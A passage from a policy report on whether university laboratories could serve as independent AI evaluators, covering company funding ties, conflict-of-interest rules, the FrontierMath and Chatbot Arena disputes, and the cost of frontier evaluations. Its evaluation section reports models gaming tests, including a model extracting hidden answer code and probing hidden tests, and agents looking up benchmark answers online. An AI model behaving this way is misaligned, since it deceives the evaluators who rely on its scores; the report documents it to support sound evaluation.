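The company keeps the rest of the evidence, and whoever holds the evidence can delay an evaluation for months, as Indiana's Medicaid program did. Federal rules required states to cooperate fully with federal evaluations, but in 2016 Indiana raised privacy concerns about giving enrollee data to CMS's contractor. By October 2017 the two sides still had no agreement, and the evaluation had no findings (GAO). In some later agreements with states, CMS reserved the right to withhold $5 million if a state did not comply. An AI developer could cite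 trade secrets or security in the same way, and a state that isn't its customer has no payment to withhold.

Randomized trials don't suit catastrophic risks either. They work for outcomes that happen often, such as wrongly delayed claims, but nobody can release a dangerous model to half the country to measure how many attacks result. Someone testing a frontier model has to estimate the danger in advance from benchmarks and red-teaming, which Ho and colleagues consider too narrow for judging a system in use.

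A university panel could still adapt California's desk reviews to AI by reading the safety frameworks that large developers must publish and telling legislators within 60 days which commitments were too vague to check. The panel would not need access to the models, and a small levy on the developers could cover the cost. It could judge whether a plan looked adequate on paper, but it would have to rely on the developer's account of how the model behaves.

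## How much academic AI research depends on AI companies

A university panel that judged developers' safety plans would be less convincing if the same developers paid for its members' research. Companies directly fund only about one in ten papers at leading AI conferences, but a much larger share of professors have taken technology companies' money at some point. Universities also buy AI companies' products, and a few own shares in AI developers. Those shares are worth far more than any grant.

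### Grants and gifts

The best-known count is several years old. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) checked whether 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received grants or awards from 14 large technology companies. They could determine this for 149 professors, of whom 77 (52%) had received such funding. Among professors who had published on AI's ethics or social effects, 19 of 33 (58%) had received it.

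The 52% leaves out 118 professors whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine. The share for the whole group would be 29% if none of them had taken company money and 73% if all of them had. Berkeley, the only American public university of the four, had the lowest share, at 18 of the 45 professors with known funding. The count also treats a small early-career prize the same as a grant that pays for a whole laboratory today. The departments are elite, and their funding may not be typical.

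In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) counted papers instead of people, using the funding acknowledgments in about 49,800 papers from ten conferences. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. In the last five years of data, public or nonprofit funders supported 51% of papers, companies supported 10%, and the rest named no funder. The two studies are compatible, because a professor who wins one Google award and then publishes fifty papers on public grants raises the first study's count but barely changes the share of company-funded papers in the second.

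Gnewuch and Ruas's data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and exclude NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. They are also a lower bound, since authors don't always acknowledge their funders. Social media research suggests how many industry ties could go unreported. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals. They found that 49% had an author with ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X recent enough to call for disclosure, but only 20% of the papers disclosed any link to industry. They also compared public records with journal editors' CVs and found that the records covered only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that some authors acknowledged company money and declared no competing interests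 in the same paper. Social media researchers depend unusually heavily on a few companies for data, so AI researchers may have fewer undisclosed ties. Still, the true share of company-funded AI papers is probably well above 9%.

Public universities take part in the largest recent program of this kind, a consortium with 15 institutions that OpenAI announced in March 2025. OpenAI committed $50 million in research grants, funding for computing and access to its models, according to its *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025). The members include the California State University system, Michigan, Ohio State, Texas A&M, Georgia and Mississippi. An equal split would give each institution about $3.3 million, but OpenAI has not said how it divides the money. Public records obtained for LAist's *Inside Cal State's big $17 million bet on ChatGPT for all* indicate that OpenAI separately gave the Texas A&M Foundation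 $50,000 in February 2025. That gift was for the university's Engineering Experiment Station, to teach people to use generative AI.

### Computing credits and campus licenses

Companies also support research by giving researchers free use of their models. The University of Michigan's agreement with OpenAI includes credits that work like prepaid access to OpenAI's models, research grants for faculty, joint projects with the company, and money for computing power from any provider the university chooses. The university's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research* describes the agreement but does not give amounts.

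The freedom to choose a provider matters to an evaluator. A laboratory with money for computing can download a rival's open model and test it alongside OpenAI's, but one with only OpenAI credits will tend to study OpenAI's models because they cost it nothing. It will also have to ask for more credits to repeat the test on the next version. A reader who looks only for cash grants could miss this dependence.

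Universities also pay AI companies for campus licenses. California State University, the country's largest four-year public system, paid OpenAI about $1.9 million for 40,000 users in the first half of 2025 and agreed to pay $15 million for 500,000 users over the following year. Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) reports that the university awarded this contract without competitive bidding. In May 2026 the university renewed it for three years at $13 million a year, covering more than 470,000 students and 63,000 faculty and staff, according to Local News Matters (2026). The partnership is OpenAI's largest with any institution of higher education.

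Cal State's new price is about $24 a person per year. UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* lists a price of $144 a year, after a 40% cut. The two aren't directly comparable, because Cal State pays for everyone, including people who never log in. But Cal State would struggle to cover half a million people at anything like the Davis rate, so OpenAI will have some influence when the contract is up for renewal.

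A university that buys an AI company's product owes the company no gratitude and may complain sooner than one that takes its grants. But the people who signed the contract have a decision to defend. Cal State renewed its ChatGPT contract while facing $144 million in budget cuts and after faculty had petitioned to cancel it. Faculty who support the contract argue that students would otherwise use the free version, which protects their data less. Martha Lincoln, an anthropologist at San Francisco State, objects that the university implies ChatGPT is "fine and safe to use" by supplying it. If a Cal State laboratory then found that ChatGPT gave students dangerous advice, it would be contradicting its own administration as well as OpenAI. The university has hired an outside firm to assess what it gets for its money, so its own faculty do not have to make that judgment.

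### Consulting, joint appointments and jobs

Personal ties are more common than grants, though many are old. Abdalla and Abdalla counted graduate fellowships, internships, consulting and past employment as well as grants, and found that 125 of the 148 professors whose history they could establish had some financial connection to a large technology company. At Berkeley, the figure was 33 of 42. An internship twenty years ago counts the same as a consulting contract today, so these totals show how common such ties are but are weak evidence of professors' current obligations to companies.

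A joint appointment is a stronger tie because it is current and usually pays a salary. Abdalla and Abdalla point to the Vector Institute in Toronto, which got about a third of its funding from industry. Its faculty had included a vice president of Google and the heads of AI groups at Uber and Nvidia. A testing center needs people who know how companies build models, but such people could hardly test their own employers' models.

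Students who test AI companies' models may have to consider their future job prospects. In 2024, about 63% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry and 32% to academia, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Industry's share had peaked at 77% in 2022, according to the blogger Boston's *AI in Academia*. The total number of graduates grew by 22% between 2022 and 2024, so roughly the same number went to industry in both years and the growth went to academia. (Stanford HAI's summary describes industry's share as flat, but it seems to mean the number of graduates.) This is an improvement for universities, but a doctoral student who tests a company's model is still more likely than not to look for work in the industry soon afterwards.

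### Shares in AI companies

The largest sums are in university endowments. The University of Michigan put $20 million into OpenAI before Microsoft's first investment in 2019. Court documents suggest that the stake could be worth about $2 billion when OpenAI goes public, according to the Miami Herald's *University of Michigan endowment to reportedly get $2 billion richer*. That is 40 times the budget of OpenAI's research consortium and equal to about a tenth of Michigan's endowment of about $20 billion. Fortune (2023) found from public records that Michigan has also invested in OpenAI's venture fund and twice in the venture firm of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

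Universities can acquire a stake in an AI developer without meaning to. The University of Colorado's endowment first invested in SpaceX in 2009, when SpaceX was only a rocket company. SpaceX now also develops AI models, and the endowment's holding is worth $289 million, or 8.2% of the endowment, according to Toledo's *SpaceX Exposure Drives University of Colorado’s 20.34% Fiscal Year Return*. The University of California's investment arm holds about $1 billion of SpaceX stock, according to Lorin's *Harvard fund discloses $2.2 billion stake in Musk’s SpaceX* (2026).

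Universities also invest in smaller AI companies, including spin-offs from their own research. In May 2026 Michigan's regents received a request, under the state's conflict-of-interest law, to authorize an investment in the AI company Geminus.ai by a fund that the university manages (University of Michigan's *Regental Action Under the State of Michigan Conflict of Interest Statute* (2026)). A stake like this would matter most if a state agency wanted to buy the company's product and asked the university to test whether it worked.

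The conflict is mainly one of appearance, because professors don't manage the endowment and a tester's salary won't change if OpenAI's share price falls. But Illinois's ban on financial interests would make it awkward for Michigan to audit OpenAI there.

### What has changed since 2020

The main study of industry's place in AI research is becoming dated. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) argued that a few companies were taking control of the field. They repeat their figures in a Brookings article, *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*. At ten leading conferences, 38% of papers in 2020 had an author from industry, up from 22% in 2000. Companies built 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. The researchers criticized the industry's dominance even though the MIT project behind the Brookings article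 discloses grants from Microsoft and IBM.

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, analyzed 56,800 papers from five AI conferences and found that the share with an industry author has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found that 1,919 of 20,549 papers (9%) at two conferences between 2010 and 2023 were collaborations between industry and academia, and that the share has fallen since about 2020 or 2021. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), however, puts collaboration at around 25% of papers in general AI and finds it rising in most subfields. The gap between 9% and 25% probably comes partly from how each study classifies authors' employers.

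*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) covers more recent papers, AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. Universities still produced the most papers, and university and company researchers wrote together less often than they would have if authors had paired up at random. Random pairing sets a high baseline, though, because most people write with colleagues at their own institution.

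A drop in the number of papers that universities and companies write together does not necessarily mean that universities have become more independent. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies may be publishing through their own channels instead. A professor can also write a paper with no company co-author but run every experiment on a company's model, paid for with that company's credits. Author counts measure dependence less well than they did when academics could build competitive models themselves, because a university may now get its research tools and its students' chatbot from the same developer.

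Cuts to federal research funding would make academic AI research more dependent on companies even if companies gave no more than they do now, because their share of the remaining money would grow. Lorin reports that threats to this funding and a shrinking number of college-age students are already straining universities' finances. If a fifth of the papers with public or nonprofit support lost it and companies took over all of them, the company-funded share of papers would double, from 10% to about 20%. Companies would be unlikely to fund all of this work, though, and research of no commercial interest might stop. That could easily include testing benefits software for a state agency. A laboratory that has lost its federal grant is also less able to refuse the conditions a company attaches to its funding.

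### Which company the tie is to

Suppose a state university licenses ChatGPT for all its students, and its testing center compares how several chatbots answer teenagers' questions about medicines. The university is tied to one of the companies being tested. Its administrators would welcome a good score for ChatGPT, and they control the center's budget. This tie is probably weaker than a grant to the testers themselves, because the testers gain nothing personally from the license. It is stronger if the center is testing how well ChatGPT serves the university's own students, because the university is then reviewing its own purchase.

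If the center tests only Anthropic's Claude, the same ChatGPT license ties the university to a rival of the company under test. This creates pressure to score Claude harshly, since a bad score would make the choice of ChatGPT look wise. Google raised a similar objection when it questioned critical work by the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, because Oracle had funded it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also say authors should disclose money from one platform when they study another. Illinois's ban covers only financial interests between the auditor and the developer, so a developer's rival could apparently fund the auditor without breaking it.

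A technology donor with no model in the comparison has less reason to care which model ranks highest. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to many competing developers, so a gift from it would be unlikely to bias a ranking of chatbots. But Nvidia would lose business if the center concluded that none of them was safe for children. The New York center's main donor, who made his money in financial data, is even further removed from AI developers. Microsoft sells its own AI products and has also financed OpenAI, so a Microsoft grant could tie a laboratory to both OpenAI and one of its competitors.

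Funding from several competing developers may keep a laboratory from favoring any one of them, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because all of the funders would still prefer an easy test.

### Replies from universities

Many researchers take no company money. Companies appear as funders of only a small minority of AI papers. In social media research, half the papers had industry ties, but only 21% of authors did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that authors with three or more papers in the leading journals were likely to have a tie, and that those with six or more almost always did. If AI is similar, a state could staff a center with researchers who have no ties, but it would have trouble finding prominent ones. It would often have to choose between an experienced evaluator with past ties and a less experienced one without them.

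Another reply is that access granted by companies makes much of the research possible. Abdalla and Abdalla, among the strongest critics of industry funding, concede that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies open systems they protect as trade secrets. Academics who want to do this work must therefore accept a conflict of interest, at least until the law compels companies to give outsiders access. This argument is strong for frontier models but weak for products that anyone can buy or that a state agency already runs.

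Private evaluators have many of the same ties, such as METR's free access to OpenAI's models and staff who leave to work for developers. A university has additional ties, such as an endowment and a campus license, but it also has far more income from other sources. An equal share of OpenAI's consortium money would be about 0.02% of the University of Michigan's $15.6 billion annual operating budget. The university could easily absorb that loss, but a laboratory that depended on the money might have to close.

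## Whether funding changes findings, and which rules limit the effect

A laboratory that depends on a developer's money has a reason to please the developer, but it may still report honestly. The best evidence on whether funding changes findings comes from medicine and pollution control, where researchers have compared evaluators who had financial ties to the companies they evaluated with evaluators who didn't.

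### Drug and device studies

Most reports of clinical trials name the funder, so researchers can compare manufacturer-funded trials with others. In 2017, Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that made such comparisons in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

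Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50% of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often. The review had only four papers on harms, too few to show a difference either way.

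These figures don't prove that money changed any result. Companies choose which products to test, and if they mostly sponsor trials of drugs they already expect to work, sponsored trials will succeed more often even without bias. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), the senior author, Lisa Bero, nevertheless called the findings "definitive evidence" of bias, a stronger claim than this kind of comparison can support.

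Sponsored trials did as well as others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). If sponsorship does bias results, it probably does so through choices the checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one. An AI developer could similarly bias an evaluation by deciding which questions the evaluator asks, even if every answer is scored correctly.

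Mixed funding may slightly reduce bias toward the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 highly cited trials with industry funding. Results favored the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those that also had other funders. Both figures are high partly because doctors cite trials of treatments that work.

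The pattern can also reverse. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared early studies of cholesterol drugs, done before trials in people. The 23 studies without industry funding found effects almost three times as large as the 15 with it. One plausible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if the early results are too optimistic, while an academic needs a result worth publishing. An AI developer may likewise want strict tests for its own use before release but lenient ones for the public.

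All of this evidence concerns companies that paid for the study itself, so it provides little information about the effects of weaker ties, such as a gift to another department or company shares held by the university's endowment.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year trial they ran with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. They decided at random which companies could choose and pay their own evaluators, which avoided the main weakness of the medical evidence.

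Since 1996 Gujarat had required heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year, under many of the rules that people now propose for AI auditors. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, factories paid about $510 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $850. Some of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back this work because they couldn't do it accurately and make a profit.

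The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers left about half under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $960 from a central fund, which covered the cost of a proper audit.
3. They sent technical experts, usually from engineering colleges, to repeat the measurements after a random 20% of audit visits.
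4. In the second year, they paid the most accurate auditors more and the least accurate less.

Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of soot and dust readings in a narrow band just below the legal limit. Only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that band, and most were above it. Under the new system, auditors reported 39% of readings in the band when the true figure was 14%, so they still favored the factories, but much less.

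The factories then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a standard measure of organic waste in water averaged roughly 300 milligrams per litre at factories under the old system and 150 at those under the new one. Other pollutants fell by less. The reform cost about $580 more per factory each year, and the researchers valued the cleaner air and water at about $7,275 per factory, though they considered both figures tentative.

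Increasing inspections alone had less effect. In a separate part of the experiment, the regulator more than doubled its own visits to some factories. It issued more warnings but few additional serious penalties, and pollution did not fall significantly.

The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed. Some of the improvement may have come from paying enough for a proper audit. The experiment also covered only private audit firms. Engineering colleges and similar institutions audited Gujarat's largest polluters, and the researchers suspected that these auditors had less reason to distort their reports but had no data to test this. The colleges also supplied most of the experts who checked the private auditors, so Gujarat is a better precedent for universities as checkers than as the main auditors.

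### OpenAI and FrontierMath

AI has had its own disputes over who pays for tests. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On December 20, OpenAI said that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while other leading models had solved less than 2%. Epoch did not acknowledge OpenAI's support until around the time of that announcement. In a later LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

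Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could also see the solutions, except those to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a check. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing its funder. Epoch later said the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Both statements could be true if only OpenAI's name was secret, but then Epoch could have told the mathematicians more than it did.

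Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed, only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Commenters replied that a developer could still benefit by testing each experimental version on the problems and keeping the changes that raised the score. An OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide o3's development. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would own even the problems meant for checking its claims.

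Epoch was willing to publish a score that embarrassed its funder, OpenAI. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that the o3 model OpenAI released in April 2025 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it, compared with the 25% OpenAI had claimed. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI's score was dishonest, since the company may have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems.

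A more direct check is to compare a model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its scores on problems whose solutions it doesn't. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* did this for GPT-5.4 Pro. In the main set, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant. A large unfair advantage would probably have shown up in both sets, but there were too few problems with withheld solutions to rule out a small one.

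Epoch has since accepted money from another developer, xAI, on better terms. xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model without any confidentiality agreement, and Epoch kept the right to publish every result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a score of 2% for Grok 4 on the 48 hardest problems and notes that technical errors affected 8 of them.

### Chatbot Arena

The other dispute concerns Arena, a ranking that Berkeley students started as Chatbot Arena. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers had privately tested many unreleased versions of their models. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. A developer could then release the version with the highest score, and the public never saw the other scores.

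Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which develops models that compete on Arena, and the others came from universities and the Allen Institute, a nonprofit laboratory. The paper acknowledges Cohere's commercial interest and explains that Cohere staff learned about the private tests after complaining to Arena that visitors were seeing one of Cohere's models too rarely. That interest is a reason to check the paper's claims carefully, but it also led the staff to discover the tests.

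Cohere tested Arena by submitting two identical copies of one model without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. But a developer still benefits from noise if it publishes only its highest score.

The size of the benefit can be estimated from the margins of error, which were about 20 points either way, implying a standard error of about 10 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, publishing the better of two identical models adds about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 adds about 20. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and it said the gain fades as visitors vote on the released model. The paper's simulations gave larger gains, about 100 points for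 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. Arena objected that those results depended on how much the versions were assumed to differ.

Arena also denied favoring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many versions as Arena had capacity for, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. It promised to state the policy more clearly and to label some scores provisional until enough new votes came in. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first replies skipped the main point, that developers could keep their low scores secret. Arena's case was weaker than its critics' on publishing scores, but probably stronger on the size of the effect.

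The policy was in place before Arena raised $100 million from investors in May 2025, so money doesn't obviously explain it. Arena needs the leading models in its ranking, so it had reason to accommodate their developers even when it was an academic project. Its financial ties have since grown. UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money, co-led a $150 million funding round in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Arena's paid evaluation service had $30 million in annualized revenue in December 2025 and more than tripled that by June, The Next Web (2026) reported. If California now asked a Berkeley laboratory whether to rely on Arena's rankings, the laboratory would be judging a company that its university partly owns.

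### When a lenient report pays

An example with invented numbers shows how rules can change an evaluator's incentives. Suppose an evaluator expects a lenient report to bring $500,000 in repeat business from the developer. If someone exposed the leniency, the evaluator would lose $2 million through fines and lost business from other clients.

- At a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss is $200,000, so leniency pays.
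- At 25%, the expected loss is $500,000, and the evaluator breaks even.
- At 30%, the expected loss is $600,000, so leniency no longer pays.

A state can discourage dishonest evaluations by raising the chance of detection or reducing the reward. Repeating 20% of tests, as in Gujarat, would create an expected loss of at most $400,000 for a dishonest evaluator, which is not enough by itself to deter it. But if random assignment also reduced the expected value of repeat business to $100,000, a detection rate above 5% would be enough. Duflo and colleagues also argue that random assignment makes it cheaper to encourage honesty.

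A university laboratory's director may gain the next grant while the university suffers most of the damage from a scandal, so the person who writes the report may have less to lose than the example suggests. Biased reports are also harder to detect in AI testing than in pollution control, because two competent testers can honestly get different scores. Many biased evaluators don't know they are biased, so penalties won't deter them, but rules that remove the financial tie work on them too.

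### What each rule can fix

**Disclosure** can reveal every kind of tie, but the ties remain. Drug trials usually name their funders, and the published results still favor sponsors. But disclosure takes little effort and helps others decide which findings to check first. Epoch's experience suggests that an evaluator should disclose its funder and the funder's access to the test before anyone starts work, and should refuse a contract that forbids this.

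**Recusal** works when an individual evaluator has a conflict of interest, but not when the university itself has one or when a company's gift pays the whole team. A small center may also have only one expert on a subject such as biological weapons, and nobody to replace her if she recuses herself.

A ban on funding from tested companies deals with a laboratory's dependence more directly. A ban covering the entire university would exclude many large campuses over gifts and shares that don't involve the testers. A state could instead bar the center and its staff from taking money, free computing or model credits from any developer whose products it tests, or from that developer's rivals. Disclosure and outside checks could cover the university's other ties. The center would then need enough public money to buy what developers now give away. The ban should apply only to official evaluators,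 since a wider one would have prevented Cohere's researchers from writing their paper.

**Pooled fees** and **random assignment** together stop a developer from choosing and paying its own tester, as the proposed federal clearinghouse would. They have the best evidence of all these rules because both were part of the Gujarat package. However, a single state may have only two or three university laboratories that can test a frontier model, and a developer could easily stay on good terms with all of them. That would be harder if several states shared a pool of laboratories.

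**Guaranteed publication** prevents a developer from hiding a bad result. Arena shows why the guarantee has to cover every version tested, including those the developer never releases. Epoch's agreement with xAI shows that a developer will sometimes accept such terms. A state contract could give the developer 30 days to point out errors and security risks, but no power to block publication. The contract should also let the evaluator choose the questions, because publishing the results can't correct a test that was too easy.

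**Repeat tests by a second university** can catch both bias and honest mistakes. The state should choose which tests to repeat after the first laboratory has reported, so the laboratory can't take extra care with only those. The second university also needs access to the test materials. Epoch can't share OpenAI's problems without OpenAI's written permission, and in June 2026 it released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. More outside readers might have found some of the errors sooner.

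**Waiting periods** before evaluators can join a company whose model they have tested reduce the temptation to please a future employer. Doctoral students would accept a one-year wait more easily than a long ban on all industry jobs, which would drive them away. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from taking a new job, so its legislature would probably have to write the rule into law.

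### Federal rules for health research and defense laboratories

Federal rules for universities already use some of these methods. The Public Health Service's rules apply to universities that receive grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and focus on individual researchers. A researcher must tell the university about financial interests related to her work, generally once payments from and shares in one company exceed $5,000 in total. The university decides whether the interest could significantly affect the research. If so, it must report the conflict to the NIH and manage it, for example by appointing an independent monitor or taking the researcher off the project. The public can also ask for the details.

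The rules do not ban company money, and they do not cover the university's own investments. The NIH is stricter with its own scientists. In 2005 it barred them from consulting for drug companies, after newspapers reported large payments.

The Defense Department has long-term agreements with university-affiliated research centers, such as Pennsylvania State University's Applied Research Laboratory, and can give them certain work without competition. In return, each center as a whole must avoid conflicts of interest and accept limits on competing with companies, much as federally funded research centers must. The department relies on these centers for advice about what companies are selling, so it has a strong reason to enforce the rules. But it can also restrict what they publish, and such restrictions would defeat much of the purpose of a public AI evaluator.

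A state center would need to require disclosures from individual researchers, as the health rules do, and to place limits on the laboratory itself, as the defense rules do. The health rules rely on the university to judge conflicts, but the state should give that decision to someone outside the university. A provost who has just negotiated a campus-wide ChatGPT license is poorly placed to decide whether a colleague's tie to OpenAI matters.

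## Whether universities have the people, computing power and methods

Rules on conflicts of interest are of little use if the laboratory can't run a good test. Tests vary greatly in difficulty. A few students could check chatbots' answers about voting in a couple of weeks, while one trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology took 153 participants and eight weeks of sessions. In most tests, skilled people's time costs more than computing, although people often worry that universities lack the computers for this work.

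### One frontier evaluation from start to finish

A state may want to know whether a new model could do several days of skilled computer work without help. Such a model might run a long cyberattack for a criminal, or speed up AI research so much that no one could supervise it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR tests for this ability. A similar evaluation would have eight steps.

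1. Threat. The testers decide which ability would be dangerous, in whose hands, and what result would change the state's mind.
2. Tasks. METR uses more than a hundred, in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. For each one an engineer has to build a computer environment, write a program that scores the result, and confirm that somebody can solve it.
3. Tools. A language model only produces text, so engineers connect it to a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands and see what happened.
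4. Elicitation. The testers try to get the model's best performance on a small practice set, changing the scaffold and fixing failures that have nothing to do with ability. They keep the main tasks separate so that they don't tune the setup to them.
5. Human comparison. Skilled professionals attempt the same tasks against the clock. METR's have about five years of relevant experience on average.
6. Runs and scoring. The model attempts each task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs for METR's set. Software and people then look for cheating, and several reviewers decide how to score the suspicious runs.
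7. Uncertainty. A statistician works out how far the result might have differed with other tasks or other people.
8. Report. The testers state what they found, how hard they tried to elicit the ability, and what they couldn't check.

In theory the runs take about a day, but machines break and tasks need repairs. METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, even when the tasks already exist.

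The budget below is for a laboratory that starts from nothing and builds 50 tasks, each of which would take a skilled person 27 hours. The staff times are illustrative, and all staff cost $100 an hour.

| Step | Staff time | Cost | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Three specialists for two weeks | $24,000 | Very little |
| Tasks | Two weeks of an engineer's time for each task | $400,000 | Rented cloud computers |
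| Tools | One engineer for a month | $16,000 | An isolated network with full logging |
| Elicitation | Two engineers for a week | $8,000 | Access to the model |
| Human comparison | Three people for each task | $405,000 | The same computers that the model uses |
| Runs and scoring | Four reviewers for a week | $31,000, including $15,000 for 300 runs of the model | Many cloud computers at once |
| Uncertainty and report | Two people for two weeks | $16,000 | Very little |

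The total is $900,000, nearly 90% of which pays for the tasks and the human comparison. Testing another model on the same tasks would cost only about $55,000, so several states could save a lot by sharing one set, provided they kept the tasks secret from developers.

But the tasks become too easy as models improve. People could finish most of METR's original tasks within eight hours. METR released an expanded set in January 2026, and its *Progress Report December* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated within weeks, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. A laboratory that built its tasks with a one-time grant would soon have an obsolete test.

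AI can't yet replace people who can design tests. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the newest models reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so this may change soon.

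Getting the tools is the easiest step for a newcomer because much of the software is free. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science department, gives away a testing program called Inspect. A team led from Princeton released another, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). Setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week without this program, and takes hours with it.

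Elicitation depends more on experience. Kapoor and colleagues tested agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions, on tasks that required using websites. Anthropic's models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's with another, so a tester who tried only one would have misjudged one company's models. Letting a model reason for longer failed to improve its accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, so testers also can't assume that the maximum setting gives the best result.

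Scoring has become harder because models cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model extracted hidden code containing the expected answer to one task, and in another it submitted work designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold, and the final measurement depended heavily on how its staff treated those runs. The Princeton-led team caught agents looking up benchmark answers online. After paying for the runs, the team also discovered that one widely available scaffold included some of the test's examples, and it had to discard those results. A university team would miss these problems if it read only the final scores.

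### Example 1: how many tasks a test needs

If a model succeeds on a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 100 tasks and a 50% success rate, that is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, about 10 points, so the model's true success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

Comparing two models takes many more tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model must attempt about

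(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570 tasks.

This assumes that each model gets its own random selection of tasks. Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number needed. If the models got different results on only a fifth of the tasks, about 620 would be enough.

Repeating each task makes the results only somewhat more precise. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Testers therefore learn something new from repetition only on the mixed third. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on those, running each of 100 tasks of this length six times would cut the margin of error from about 10 points to 8, at six times the cost.

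*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes a set of 228 METR tasks, far fewer than 1,570. A state should therefore be wary of any ranking that separates leading models by a few points on hand-built tasks. Tests made of such tasks are more useful for detecting a large jump in ability.

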